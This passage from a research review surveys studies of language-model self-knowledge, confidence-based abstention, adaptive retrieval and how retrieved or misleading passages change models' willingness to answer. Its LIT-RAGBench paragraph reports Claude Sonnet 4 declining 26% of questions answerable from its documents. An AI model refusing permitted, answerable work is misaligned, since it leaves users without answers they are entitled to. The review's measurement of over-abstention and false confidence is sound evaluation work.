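Similarity is a more serious alternative explanation. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out that every model is more similar to itself than to any other, so its statements may match its own behaviour best without any introspection. They asked 21 open models which of two sentences was better English and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. Some of the models differed from each other only in the random numbers used at the start of training. A model's replies matched the probabilities of similar models better than those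 of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than similarity would predict.

Mayne and colleagues compared each model only with models from other families, so their test can't exclude this explanation. Ashuach and colleagues didn't use near-twins either. If a near-twin's activations predicted a model's success as well as the model's own activations did, the advantage they found would be shared by similar models rather than specific to one model.

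The two studies of self-report also contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they behave in certain ways across many situations, and a model may not represent those rates anywhere while processing a single prompt. Mayne and colleagues asked for the reasons behind one decision. Neither study tested whether a model can report that it knows a particular fact.

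### Prediction without privileged access

A person deciding whether to trust an answer needs an accurate forecast, and it doesn't matter much whether that forecast comes from the model itself. Xiao and colleagues trained a single external predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on graded replies from eight models. Its AUROC on Llama3-70B's replies was 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own P(True). This comparison favours the predictor, because Llama had no training for the task. In a fairer test, the predictor reached 0.876 on replies from Phi-3-mini, a model it had not been trained on, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained only on Phi-3-mini's replies.

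Part of this success comes from checking the reply against the predictor's own knowledge. Knowing which model answered mattered much less. In a version that otherwise received only the question and the chosen option, removing the model's name lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. When Xiao and colleagues moved the predictor from exam questions to trivia, its AUROC was as good as that of a predictor trained on trivia, but its calibration was worse, with an error of 0.105 compared with 0.023. Recalibrating it with 5% of the marked trivia replies reduced the error to 0.031.

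This makes an outside predictor practical for companies that rent a model and can't access its activations. It is more limited when a system must choose which of several models should answer, because only information about how the models differ can help with that choice, and the difficulty they share provides none.

Retrieval systems already compute an embedding of each question. The results of *Masked by Consensus* suggest that a probe on that embedding, trained on the model's graded answers, may predict closed-book success almost as well as a probe on the model's activations. Ashuach and colleagues used an embedding model with 8 billion parameters, and the smaller ones in many search systems may do worse. Unlike a similarity score, such a probe is specific to one model, because it learns from that model's successes and failures. A builder who switches models would have to grade the new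 model's answers and retrain the probe.

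## Which signal tells a system when to abstain or to search?

A forecast of the model's success, whether from the model itself or an outside predictor, matters only if the system acts on it. When failure looks likely, the system can abstain or search for evidence before answering.

### A retrieval score against the model's confidence

At Google DeepMind, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared a retrieval score directly with a model's confidence as explanations of when the model abstains. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple choice, with a smaller model writing the wrong options. For the Rosenblatt Award question, the options were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate, which isn't even a person. The main experiment had three steps:

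1. GPT-4o chose one of four options and had no way to abstain. Its confidence was the probability it gave to the chosen option, rescaled using 1,000 other questions to improve calibration.
2. GPT-4o answered the same questions with a fifth option, abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did.
3. The researchers fitted logistic regressions to find out which measurements predicted abstention in the second step.

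GPT-4o gave its confidence before it could abstain, so deciding to abstain could not affect the confidence measurement. It answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first step. In the second step, it abstained on 56.6%, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong.

The researchers computed the retrieval score by sending each question to Wikipedia's search function and taking the first 500 characters of up to three articles. A small embedding model converted the question and the extracts into vectors, and the score was the highest cosine similarity between the question and any extract. The search failed for 320 questions, which received a score of zero. Some extracts had negative similarities, so a failed search could score higher than a successful one.

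The regression on confidence alone was

Pr(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.746 − 4.871c))

where *c* is the confidence. The predicted chance of abstaining is 78% at a confidence of 0.3 and 16% at 0.9. To compare predictors, the researchers used a pseudo-R², which is 1 minus the log-likelihood of the regression divided by that of a model that predicts the same abstention rate for every question. It is zero if the predictor doesn't help at all. The table also gives results from a later experiment, in which the prompt told GPT-4o how confident it had to be before answering.

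| Predictor of abstention | Free choice | With an instructed cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.106 | 0.241 |
| Question difficulty | 0.019 | 0.141 |
| Embedding of the question | 0.017 | 0.114 |
| Retrieval score | 0.005 | 0.113 |
| Instructed cutoff alone | – | 0.105 |

Confidence explained GPT-4o's abstentions far better than the retrieval score did, though it still left most of the variation unexplained. When GPT-4o chose freely whether to abstain, adding the retrieval score to confidence did not significantly improve the explanation. When its instructions set a cutoff, GPT-4o abstained slightly less on questions with high retrieval scores.

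The gap between 0.106 and 0.005 overstates the evidence against retrieval scores. GPT-4o never received the Wikipedia extracts, so they could not influence its decision to abstain. The retriever was also crude, because the opening of an article rarely contains the kind of detail that SimpleQA questions require. Finally, the regression explains abstention, not correctness, and a model can decline a question that it would have answered correctly.

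The study also measured each question's difficulty by how often GPT-4o answered it correctly in 20 runs, with the options in a different order each time. This measure's correlation with the retrieval score was 0.034, which is indistinguishable from zero with 1,000 questions. How closely Wikipedia's text matched a question therefore barely predicted whether GPT-4o could answer it from memory. The top retrieval score did better in the tests by Tian and colleagues, where the model had the passages in its prompt and the score described text that it used.

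### How well models act on their confidence

GPT-4o's decisions to abstain were not very selective. It declined more than half of the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for the model's confidence on the calibration questions. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a simple cutoff that accepted the same share of questions would give an accuracy of about 94%. The room for improvement may be smaller, because the AUROC could be too high. For another model, Gemma 3 27B, they report 0.81 in one place and 0.62 in another.

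Telling a model which cutoff to use didn't produce that cutoff. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when the instructed cutoff *T* was roughly

T = 1.80c − 97.6

with both numbers in percent. At 80% confidence, it abstained half the time when the instructed cutoff was only 46%. Under the scoring rule that costs 4 points for a wrong answer, the right cutoff is 80%. Given that instruction, GPT-4o would need a confidence of nearly 99% to answer even half the time. Gemma had the opposite problem. With the original wording, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the cutoff reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. A builder with access to word probabilities would probably do better to apply the cutoff in software than to describe it in the prompt.

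In all four models that the researchers analysed, the confidence a model stated in words also helped to predict whether it would abstain, even after they accounted for the probabilities of the answer options. Yet stated confidence was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

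### Steering confidence from inside

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the correlation between confidence and abstention is causal by changing Gemma's activations while it processed the question, a technique called activation steering.

They collected 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it preferred its answer only slightly. Gemma was right on all 50, so the two groups differed in confidence and not in accuracy. Subtracting the average activation of the second group from that of the first gave a direction *v*. On 500 other questions, they added a multiple of this direction to the activations *r* at a chosen layer:

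new r = r + αv

Steering with a positive α should make the model more confident, and a negative α should make it less confident. Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

| | Low-confidence steering | High-confidence steering |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
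| Answered correctly | 19.8% | 49.9% |
| Answered wrongly | 13.7% | 43.1% |
| Accuracy when answering | 59.2% | 53.7% |

The middle two rows follow from the study's abstention rates and accuracies. Between the two steering extremes, Gemma gave about 30 more right answers per hundred questions and about 29 more wrong ones. Steering changed how willing the model was to answer much more than it changed which questions it answered.

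The experiment shows that the direction influences abstention, but it's less clear that the direction represents only confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the two groups by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the direction may partly encode a preference for the fifth option, abstaining. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstention option to the real answers. In a model that picks the most probable option, that shift is nearly the same as abstaining less. A direction built from the first step, where the model couldn't abstain, would have been a cleaner test.

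### When a search helps

Deciding whether to search requires more information than deciding whether to abstain. A search is worthwhile when the documents are expected to improve accuracy enough to justify retrieving them. Tian and colleagues tried to predict this improvement, the difference between accuracy with and without the documents. A model's self-knowledge estimates only its accuracy without them. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that a controller overseeing an agent needs to predict whether stepping in would change the outcome, as well as how likely the agent is to fail.

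Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured both sides of this difference when they compared 35 methods of adaptive retrieval, in which a system decides when to search. They tested Llama-3.1-8B with BM25 search over Wikipedia on 500 questions from each of six datasets. Questions in the last three datasets below typically require facts from several pages.

*LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (Marina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) reuses these answers and reports the accuracy of a system with perfect self-knowledge, which would search only when its closed-book answer was wrong. Subtracting the accuracy of never searching from this figure gives the share of questions where a search corrects a wrong answer, and subtracting the accuracy of always searching gives the share where it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

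| Dataset | Never search | Always search | Rescued | Spoiled | Perfect self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 10.0% | 12.6% | 73.6% |
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 16.2% | 11.2% | 60.8% |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 18.4% | 4.8% | 36.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 18.2% | 12.6% | 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 17.4% | 5.0% | 46.0% |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 5.8% | 6.4% | 16.4% |

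Searching raised accuracy on SQuAD from 17.6% to 31.2% but lowered it on TriviaQA from 63.6% to 61.0%. The drop on TriviaQA could be noise, since searching corrected 50 wrong answers and replaced 63 right ones with wrong ones, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in four. But searching changed the result for 113 of the 500 TriviaQA questions, and a system that searched only when it helped would reach 73.6%.

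A model that knew exactly which questions it would get wrong would still waste many searches. On TriviaQA it would search for 36% of the questions, but searching would help on only 10%. On the other searched questions, it would be wrong with or without the documents. A signal about the quality of the search could in principle identify those cases, but a retrieval score comes too late to prevent the wasted searches because the system has to search before it can compute one.

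### Uncertainty measures and complex pipelines

Of the 35 methods, 27 are general uncertainty measures and eight are pipelines designed for adaptive retrieval. Mean entropy, one of the simplest measures, computes how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words at each word of a closed-book answer, and averages the results. Lexical similarity compares several sampled answers. A small classifier, trained on questions with known outcomes, then uses such a score to determine whether the system searches.

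The pipelines are more elaborate. DRAGIN monitors word probabilities as the model writes, searches when an important word is uncertain, and rewrites the query each time. Rowen checks whether answers agree across languages or models. SeaKR measures the consistency of the model's internal states. AdaptiveRAG trains a separate model to choose between no search, one search and several. In the table, AUROC measures how well each method's signal predicts whether the model answers correctly without searching.

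| Method | TriviaQA accuracy | Model calls | Searches | AUROC | 2WikiMultiHopQA accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGIN | 66.6% | 4.1 | 2.06 | 0.52 | 45.6% | 0.46 |
| Rowen (comparing models) | 65.6% | 28.7 | 7.12 | 0.44 | 44.4% | 0.51 |
| SeaKR | 65.6% | 14.6 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 39.8% | 0.37 |
| AdaptiveRAG | 62.8% | 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 45.4% | 0.71 |
| Mean entropy | 65.0% | 1.3 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 37.8% | 0.68 |
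| Lexical similarity | 64.6% | 1.2 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 37.6% | 0.63 |

On TriviaQA, mean entropy came within two points of the best pipeline while using about a third of the model calls and a seventh of the searches. With 500 questions, two points is well within the margin of error. The pipelines did clearly better on 2WikiMultiHopQA, although the study describes the two groups as comparable on multi-hop questions. This advantage probably comes from searching several times, which a question may require when its answer draws on several pages, rather than from better decisions about whether to search.

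DRAGIN gave the most accurate answers on both datasets, yet its signal was no better than chance at separating questions the model could answer alone from those it couldn't. In the study's analysis, it put virtually every question in the second group. A system can therefore produce good answers without self-knowledge if it searches often enough. Better self-knowledge also does not guarantee more accurate answers. SeaKR had the best AUROC on TriviaQA but was no more accurate than Rowen.

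Simple measures also avoided searches mainly on one dataset, TriviaQA. The five measures that Moskvoretskii and colleagues examined most closely triggered a search for 22% to 30% of TriviaQA questions and 58% to 88% of those in Natural Questions. On the other four datasets they triggered a search for at least 90% of questions, so they barely differed from always searching. Searching this often was partly justified, because the model got 68% to 89% of those questions wrong without documents. When the researchers trained the classifier on one dataset and used it on another, answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but the system tended to search more.

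Sampling takes more computation than the table implies. For lexical similarity, the number of model calls is the number of searches plus one, so it apparently leaves out the extra sampled answers. Marina and colleagues measured computation directly on Natural Questions. A measure based on sampled answers took about four times as much computation as calculating the maximum entropy of a single answer, and Rowen took almost 70 times as much.

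### Popularity and other clues in the question

A system can also decide from the question alone. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article as the signal, reasoning that a model remembers more about subjects that people often write about. They tested it on PopQA, 14,000 questions they generated from a database of facts, with subjects ranging from famous to obscure.

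The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was about 0.4 for GPT-3 and about 0.1 for GPT-Neo-1.3B, a much smaller model. The correlation also depended on the kind of fact. For instance, models could often guess a person's country from the name, so popularity mattered little for those questions.

Searching corrected GPT-3's answers to 17% of all questions and made its answers to another 10% wrong. The retrieved paragraph contained the answer for 88% of the corrected questions, compared with 14% of the questions that searching made wrong. Most of the new errors therefore came from failed searches on questions GPT-3 could answer without help.

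Mallen and colleagues used questions with known answers to set a popularity cutoff for each kind of fact, and their system searched only for facts less popular than the cutoff. The best version answered 46.5% of PopQA questions correctly, 5.3 points more than the best system that always or never searched. The gain was much smaller for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, whose memory was seldom more reliable than search.

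In an extreme case from *When to Retrieve* (2024), the best popularity cutoff for Llama-2-7B triggered a search on 99.86% of PopQA questions, so popularity hardly influenced the decision. Page views measure how obscure a subject is and are the same for every model, so a builder has to set a new cutoff for each model to estimate what it knows.

Marina and colleagues extended the idea to 27 features in seven groups, including page views, the number of database entries about the subject and the type of question. They report that on every dataset at least one group matched the uncertainty measures without an extra call to the model. On TriviaQA, using the type of question to decide when to search gave 64.0% accuracy with searches on 29% of questions, compared with 65.0% accuracy and searches on 22% for maximum entropy.

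The match is less impressive on the other datasets because most of the features triggered a search nearly every time. On HotpotQA, using page views as the signal led to a search for 94% of the questions and an accuracy of 41.0%, the same as always searching. Choosing the best of seven groups after seeing the results also favours the features.

One of the groups resembles a retrieval score. A reranker-style model estimated the probability that each retrieved passage was relevant. A classifier then used the lowest, highest and average probability, along with the length of the text, to decide whether the documents were needed. The system had to search for every question to obtain these numbers, so it saved no searches. Its accuracy was below that of the better fixed rule, always searching or never searching, on four of the six datasets and the same on the other two. Maximum entropy matched or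 beat the better fixed rule on all six, though mostly by less than a point.

### How search agents decide

In current products, the model usually makes this decision itself. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to four commercial models that could search the web. They then switched off the search tool and resent the prompts that had triggered a search. A language model scored the replies' factual accuracy out of 5.

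| Model | Prompts with a search | Score with search | Same prompts, search off | Score on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Claude searched almost six times as often as GPT on the same prompts. For three of the models, searching improved replies to the prompts they chose to search for, while it made Claude's replies more complete but slightly less factual. Differences this small call for caution because the scores fell within one point of human ratings only 67% to 77% of the time.

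Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at judging when they don't need to search, because their replies scored highest on the prompts they answered without searching. But those prompts may have been easier, and the researchers didn't test whether forcing a search would have improved the replies.

The developer's instructions explain part of the difference in how often models search. When the researchers gave o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched on 478 prompts, down from 634. The reverse swap raised GPT-5.3-chat's count only from 140 to 169, so most of the difference came from the models themselves.

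Recent events provide a clearer test because the right decision is known. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested five commercial models on news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after their training had ended, and on facts they should know. Without a search tool, the models should have abstained on all the news questions, but they did so on only 43% to 77%. They abstained on at most 0.5% of the others. The study found that part of this difference came from sensitivity to wording rather than self-knowledge. A model can react to a question that sounds like recent news without checking whether it knows the answer. The study therefore interprets its scores as measures of what triggers a search.

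Asking a model whether it needs a tool doesn't reliably tell a system when to search. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) asked models this as a yes-or-no question and compared their answers with whether they could solve each task unaided. The answers matched actual need poorly, and models' behaviour on real tasks could differ considerably from what they had said. The study's main analysis instead uses probes of the models' internal activations.

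Models also tend to search for too long. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) allowed o4-mini between 0 and 19 rounds of searching. The first search improved its answers considerably, and accuracy peaked at around seven rounds, but the cost per correct response kept rising. Raising reasoning effort from low to high almost tripled the cost, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 74.1% to 74.6%.

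Training can encourage needless searching if it rewards only the final answer. *SAAS* (2026) measured how often agents based on Qwen2.5-7B searched when they could answer a question without help. Two existing agents, StepSearch and HiPRAG, did so 99.9% and 100% of the time. SAAS adds a penalty for searches beyond the number a question requires, which reduced the rate, though only to 45.9%. Its rate of redundant searches during reasoning was 6.3%, compared with 24.3% for StepSearch.

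## What does retrieved text do to a model's confidence and its willingness to abstain?

Most of the evidence on self-knowledge comes from closed-book answers. Retrieved documents in the prompt may supply a fact the model lacks, but they may also make it more confident in a wrong answer or lead it to decline a question it could have answered from memory.

### Sufficient text can be false

Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context requires only that the text support a plausible answer. The reader may combine facts but may not invent a missing link. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is insufficient for a question about Bob's birthplace, but it becomes sufficient if the text adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Similarly, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris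 in Texas, but it becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

Joren and colleagues deliberately let false text count as sufficient, because a system in use has no reference answer to compare the text with. A sufficiency check can therefore detect missing evidence but not false evidence.

Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the definition to thousands of questions, using written instructions and one worked example. It was tested on 115 pairs of questions and texts that people had labelled, many of them with closely related text that lacked the answer. Gemini agreed with the human labels 93% of the time, or 87% without the worked example. Checking whether the text contained the reference answer matched the labels 81% of the time. With only 115 pairs, Gemini's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 96%.

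### Fewer abstentions with documents

Joren and colleagues then compared how often three leading models of 2024 abstained with and without retrieved documents.

| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

These figures suggest that any text in the prompt may raise a model's confidence, though they don't measure it. Abstaining less is not a fault in itself, since the benchmark questions have answers and a model that finds one in a document should give it.

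Dividing the questions by whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer them gives better evidence of a problem. When the text was insufficient, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially on questions that required several facts. Wrong answers usually outnumbered abstentions even when the text was sufficient, so better retrieval alone would not have removed the errors.

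Claude abstained more than Gemini and GPT-4o when the retrieved text was insufficient, but it also answered fewer of those questions correctly. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4, had a similar trade-off in *LIT-RAGBench* (2026). It abstained on every question with contradictory evidence, as it should have, but also on 26% of the questions that could be answered from its documents, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5.

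### Correct answers from insufficient text

The models in the study by Joren and colleagues still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient, mainly because they had learned many of the answers in training. Some questions were also easy to guess, such as whether there would be a total eclipse in the United States that year.

In other cases, the text supplied part of the answer and the model's memory supplied the rest. One question was which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The text listed the film's actresses but not their television roles. Retrieved text can also clarify an ambiguous question without answering it. In a few of the cases, the automatic rater or the grader had made a mistake.

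Joren and colleagues removed the questions that a model had answered correctly without documents, and many correct answers remained. Memory could still explain them. A model that recalls Sugeno in seven of twenty attempts will usually fail a single closed-book trial, and related text may help it recall the name.

### An abstention rule with two inputs

Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would discard all of these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence, in four steps:

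1. A smaller and cheaper rater, FLAMe, divides the retrieved text into chunks of 1,600 tokens. It labels the whole text sufficient if any single chunk is.
2. The system measures the model's confidence. For open models, this is P(True), based on 20 sampled answers that the model judges five times. For commercial models, where so many calls would be expensive, the prompt asks for the two most likely answers with their probabilities.
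3. A logistic regression, fitted to answers already marked right or wrong, combines the two numbers into one score.
4. The system abstains if the score falls on the wrong side of a cutoff, which the builder can move to trade answer rate against accuracy.

With *c* for confidence and *s* equal to 1 for sufficient text and 0 otherwise, the rule has the form

Pr(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁c + w₂s))

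Suppose the fitted values are b = −2, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1.5, and the cutoff is 60%. An answer with a confidence of 0.5 gets 73% if the text is sufficient and 38% if it isn't, so the system gives the answer in the first case and withholds it in the second. An answer with a confidence of 0.9 gets 67% even if the text is insufficient, so a model that seems to know the answer may still give it.

The rule raised accuracy on answered questions by 2% to 10% compared with confidence alone. The largest gain, just over 10%, was for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA when the system answered only the questions it scored highest. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 5% on the same dataset when it answered about 70% of the questions. On MuSiQue, where Gemma got only 18.4% of questions right, the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero, so the label made no difference. The first step may be part of the reason,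 because a question that needs facts from two chunks may have no single sufficient chunk.

Training the models to say "I don't know" was less successful. The retrained models often gave more correct answers, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

### Questions that no document can answer

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) measured the same change in abstention with newer models and found the opposite effect. It tested 27 models on 300 questions about features that the Minecraft wiki documented only after 31 March 2025. The models could search only a copy of the wiki from that date. The answers were not in that copy or, as far as an audit could determine, in the models' training data, so abstaining was always the right response to these questions. Another 700 questions had answers in the old wiki.

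One question is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the old wiki lists only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and don't count it as abstention, because the model has no way to verify that the game still lacks the item.

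The table shows averages over 40 configurations, since 13 of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning. Its third row follows from the first two.

| | No search | One search | Up to three rounds of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Premise denial | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Attempted answer | About 50% | About 30% | About 36% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

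The two studies are compatible. Retrieved documents let models answer questions that have answers, which lowers abstention on ordinary benchmarks. When an answer doesn't exist, the retrieved text may make the gap easier to notice, as when a page lists every kind of armour except copper. But the more worrying 2024 finding still holds for many newer models, since they failed to abstain on over two-fifths of the unanswerable questions after one search.

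The models differed widely. With one search and no extended reasoning, Gemma 4 31B abstained correctly on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and Qwen3.5 27B on 36.0%. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted how often it did so. The test included no Claude model and only the smaller versions of GPT-5, so it doesn't show how the strongest models behave.

Further searching made abstention worse and barely improved accuracy. GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, but after more searching it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. The prompt may contribute to such errors, because it asked whether the text was sufficient to answer, rather than whether the model should answer at all.

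Text that looks more relevant also tends to discourage abstention, as Amiraz and colleagues found with distracting passages. Thakur and colleagues found that adding both query rewriting and a reranker lowered correct abstention in all 12 models they tested. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), the abstention rate on unanswerable questions was 95% with random passages, but 74% to 77% when BM25 or one of two embedding models chose passages on the right subject.

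However, the effect of reranking on abstention can vary with the number of passages in the prompt. *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (2026) tested a model on 209 questions about things that a recorded conversation never mentioned. With three passages, the model correctly abstained on 63.6% of the questions when cosine similarity chose the passages and 48.8% when a language model reranked them. With 20 passages, it correctly abstained on 47.8% with cosine similarity and 53.1% with reranking.

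### Five conditions for an uncertainty measure

In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) set out how a sound measure of uncertainty should change when retrieval adds text to the prompt. They compare the model's answers without and with the retrieved text. Most of their examples use the question "What is the name of Manchester United's stadium?" (Old Trafford).

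| Condition | Example | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|
| The answer stays the same and the text supports it | "Old Trafford" both times, with a text that names Old Trafford | Fall |
| The answer stays the same and the text contradicts it | "Wembley" both times, with the same text | Rise |
| The answer changes to one that the text supports | "Wembley", then "Old Trafford" | Fall |
| The answer changes to one that the text contradicts | "Old Trafford", then "Wembley" | Rise |
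| The answer stays the same and the text is unrelated | The same author for *The Origin of Species* both times, with a text on another subject | Stay about the same |

The study tested seven measures, including semantic entropy, on two older open models, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. The measures generally met the two conditions that require uncertainty to fall but failed the two that require it to rise. Results were mixed on the condition for unrelated text, which no measure met on every dataset.

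One would expect this pattern if almost any text lowered the uncertainty scores. One such score, EigV, roughly estimates the number of different meanings among ten sampled answers. For Mistral on PopQA, it averaged 4.18 without documents and 1.08 with either a relevant or an irrelevant one. In the irrelevant case, Mistral may have replied each time that the document lacked the answer, which would count as agreement. But EigV also fell, from 3.57 to 1.45, on questions where Llama-2 changed from a right answer to a wrong one despite having the right document.

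Newer models don't always meet even the first condition. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) tested three recent open models on questions they answered correctly both with and without documents. Relevant documents significantly raised the probability the models assigned to their own words in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, but not for any of the three models on Natural Questions.

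Soudani and colleagues propose a correction that multiplies the uncertainty score by

k₄ − (k₁E + k₂R₁ + k₃R₂)

where *E* measures whether the two answers mean the same thing, *R₁* is the text's support for the closed-book answer, and *R₂* is its support for the new one. In the best version, a fact-checking model called MiniCheck estimates the support, and the constants k₁ to k₄ are 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 1.20. If the model keeps an answer that the text fully supports, the multiplier is 1.20 − 1.00 = 0.20, which reduces uncertainty to a fifth. If it changes from a supported answer to an unsupported one, the multiplier is 1.15.

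This correction raised the AUROC of four measures by 0.03 to 0.10 with Llama-2. For example, the AUROC of semantic entropy on Natural Questions rose from 0.675 to 0.759. But a multiplier of 1.15 is often too small to reverse the general fall in uncertainty. For semantic entropy on PopQA, the share of cases meeting the fourth condition rose only from 29% to 41%.

The conditions assume that the retrieved text is true and doesn't contradict itself. Most of the correction's effect comes from *R₂*, the text's support for the new answer, so the correction, like any check against a source, can mislead when the source is wrong. If a misprinted page leads a model to replace "Old Trafford" with "Wembley", the multiplier is 0.30, and the system becomes much more confident in the wrong answer.

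### Missing and misleading passages

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested what happens when that assumption is false. The study used three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA. Each question came with five passages, in four versions:

- **Good:** all five slots contained passages that support the right answer, with repeats where necessary.
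- **Degraded:** three slots contained supporting passages, and two contained related passages without the answer.
- **Missing:** all five passages were related but lacked the answer.
- **Misleading:** one supporting passage had a false answer in place of the right one, and the other four passages lacked the answer.

For the question "Who sang 'I'm gonna run away from you?'", Setiawan replaced the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer in an otherwise unchanged passage. Only 532 questions allowed such a clean replacement. The models should have answered when the text was good or degraded and abstained when it was missing or misleading.

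The simplest prompt told the model to answer only from the context. A second also told it to abstain if the context was insufficient, and a third added that it should first reason about whether the context was sufficient. Two other methods also used a closed-book answer. With the conflict check, the model abstained if a confident closed-book answer differed from the answer based on the documents. With the entailment check, it abstained if any passage contradicted the closed-book answer.

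| Method | Answered with misleading text | Answered with good text | Abstained on known answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% |
| Instruction and reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Conflict check | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Entailment check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

The last column shows results with good text for only the questions the model answered correctly under the second prompt, so the 0% in that row is true by definition.

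With an instruction to abstain, models answered at most 1% of the questions when the answer was missing from the retrieved text. With one misleading passage, they answered 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name and only 3% were correct. Llama-3.1-8B abstained on every eligible question from Natural Questions when the answer was missing, but answered 74.3% of the same questions when the text was misleading.

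The instruction fails because it tells the model to abstain if the context lacks enough information, and a passage that names Anne Archer as the singer is sufficient context under the definition above. A model that reasons more carefully about sufficiency should reach the same conclusion, which is consistent with how little the third prompt helped. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a result in line with Setiawan's for its own instruction to answer from the documents.

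Detecting the false name requires other evidence, and these models had very little. The four remaining passages contained nothing about the answer, and without documents the models answered only 12% of these questions correctly. Counting every answer as a failure of judgement is therefore somewhat harsh, since a careful human reader without outside knowledge would often have made the same mistake.

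The two checks that used closed-book answers caught many more of the misleading passages, but the conflict check also withheld about half of the good answers in the last column. The entailment check withheld fewer, but it couldn't catch an altered passage when the model's memory gave the same wrong answer. Setiawan presents both checks as ways to diagnose the problem rather than as solutions to use in practice.

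Models abstained more often on misleading HotpotQA questions (81.7%) than on misleading Natural Questions ones (52.4%). Setiawan suggests that replacing one name in a chain of facts often creates an inconsistency that a model can detect. A false statement that is consistent with the surrounding text is probably harder to detect.

### Stated confidence with bad passages

Misleading text can leave stated confidence unchanged while accuracy falls. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model based on it, a passage with the right answer, then added two that supported a wrong one. The models stayed about as confident, but their calibration became much worse. Adding irrelevant passages raised their average confidence. In *URAG* (2026), by contrast, irrelevant documents made most systems less certain as well as less accurate on two of its three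 tasks. Builders therefore can't assume that irrelevant text will always raise or always lower confidence.

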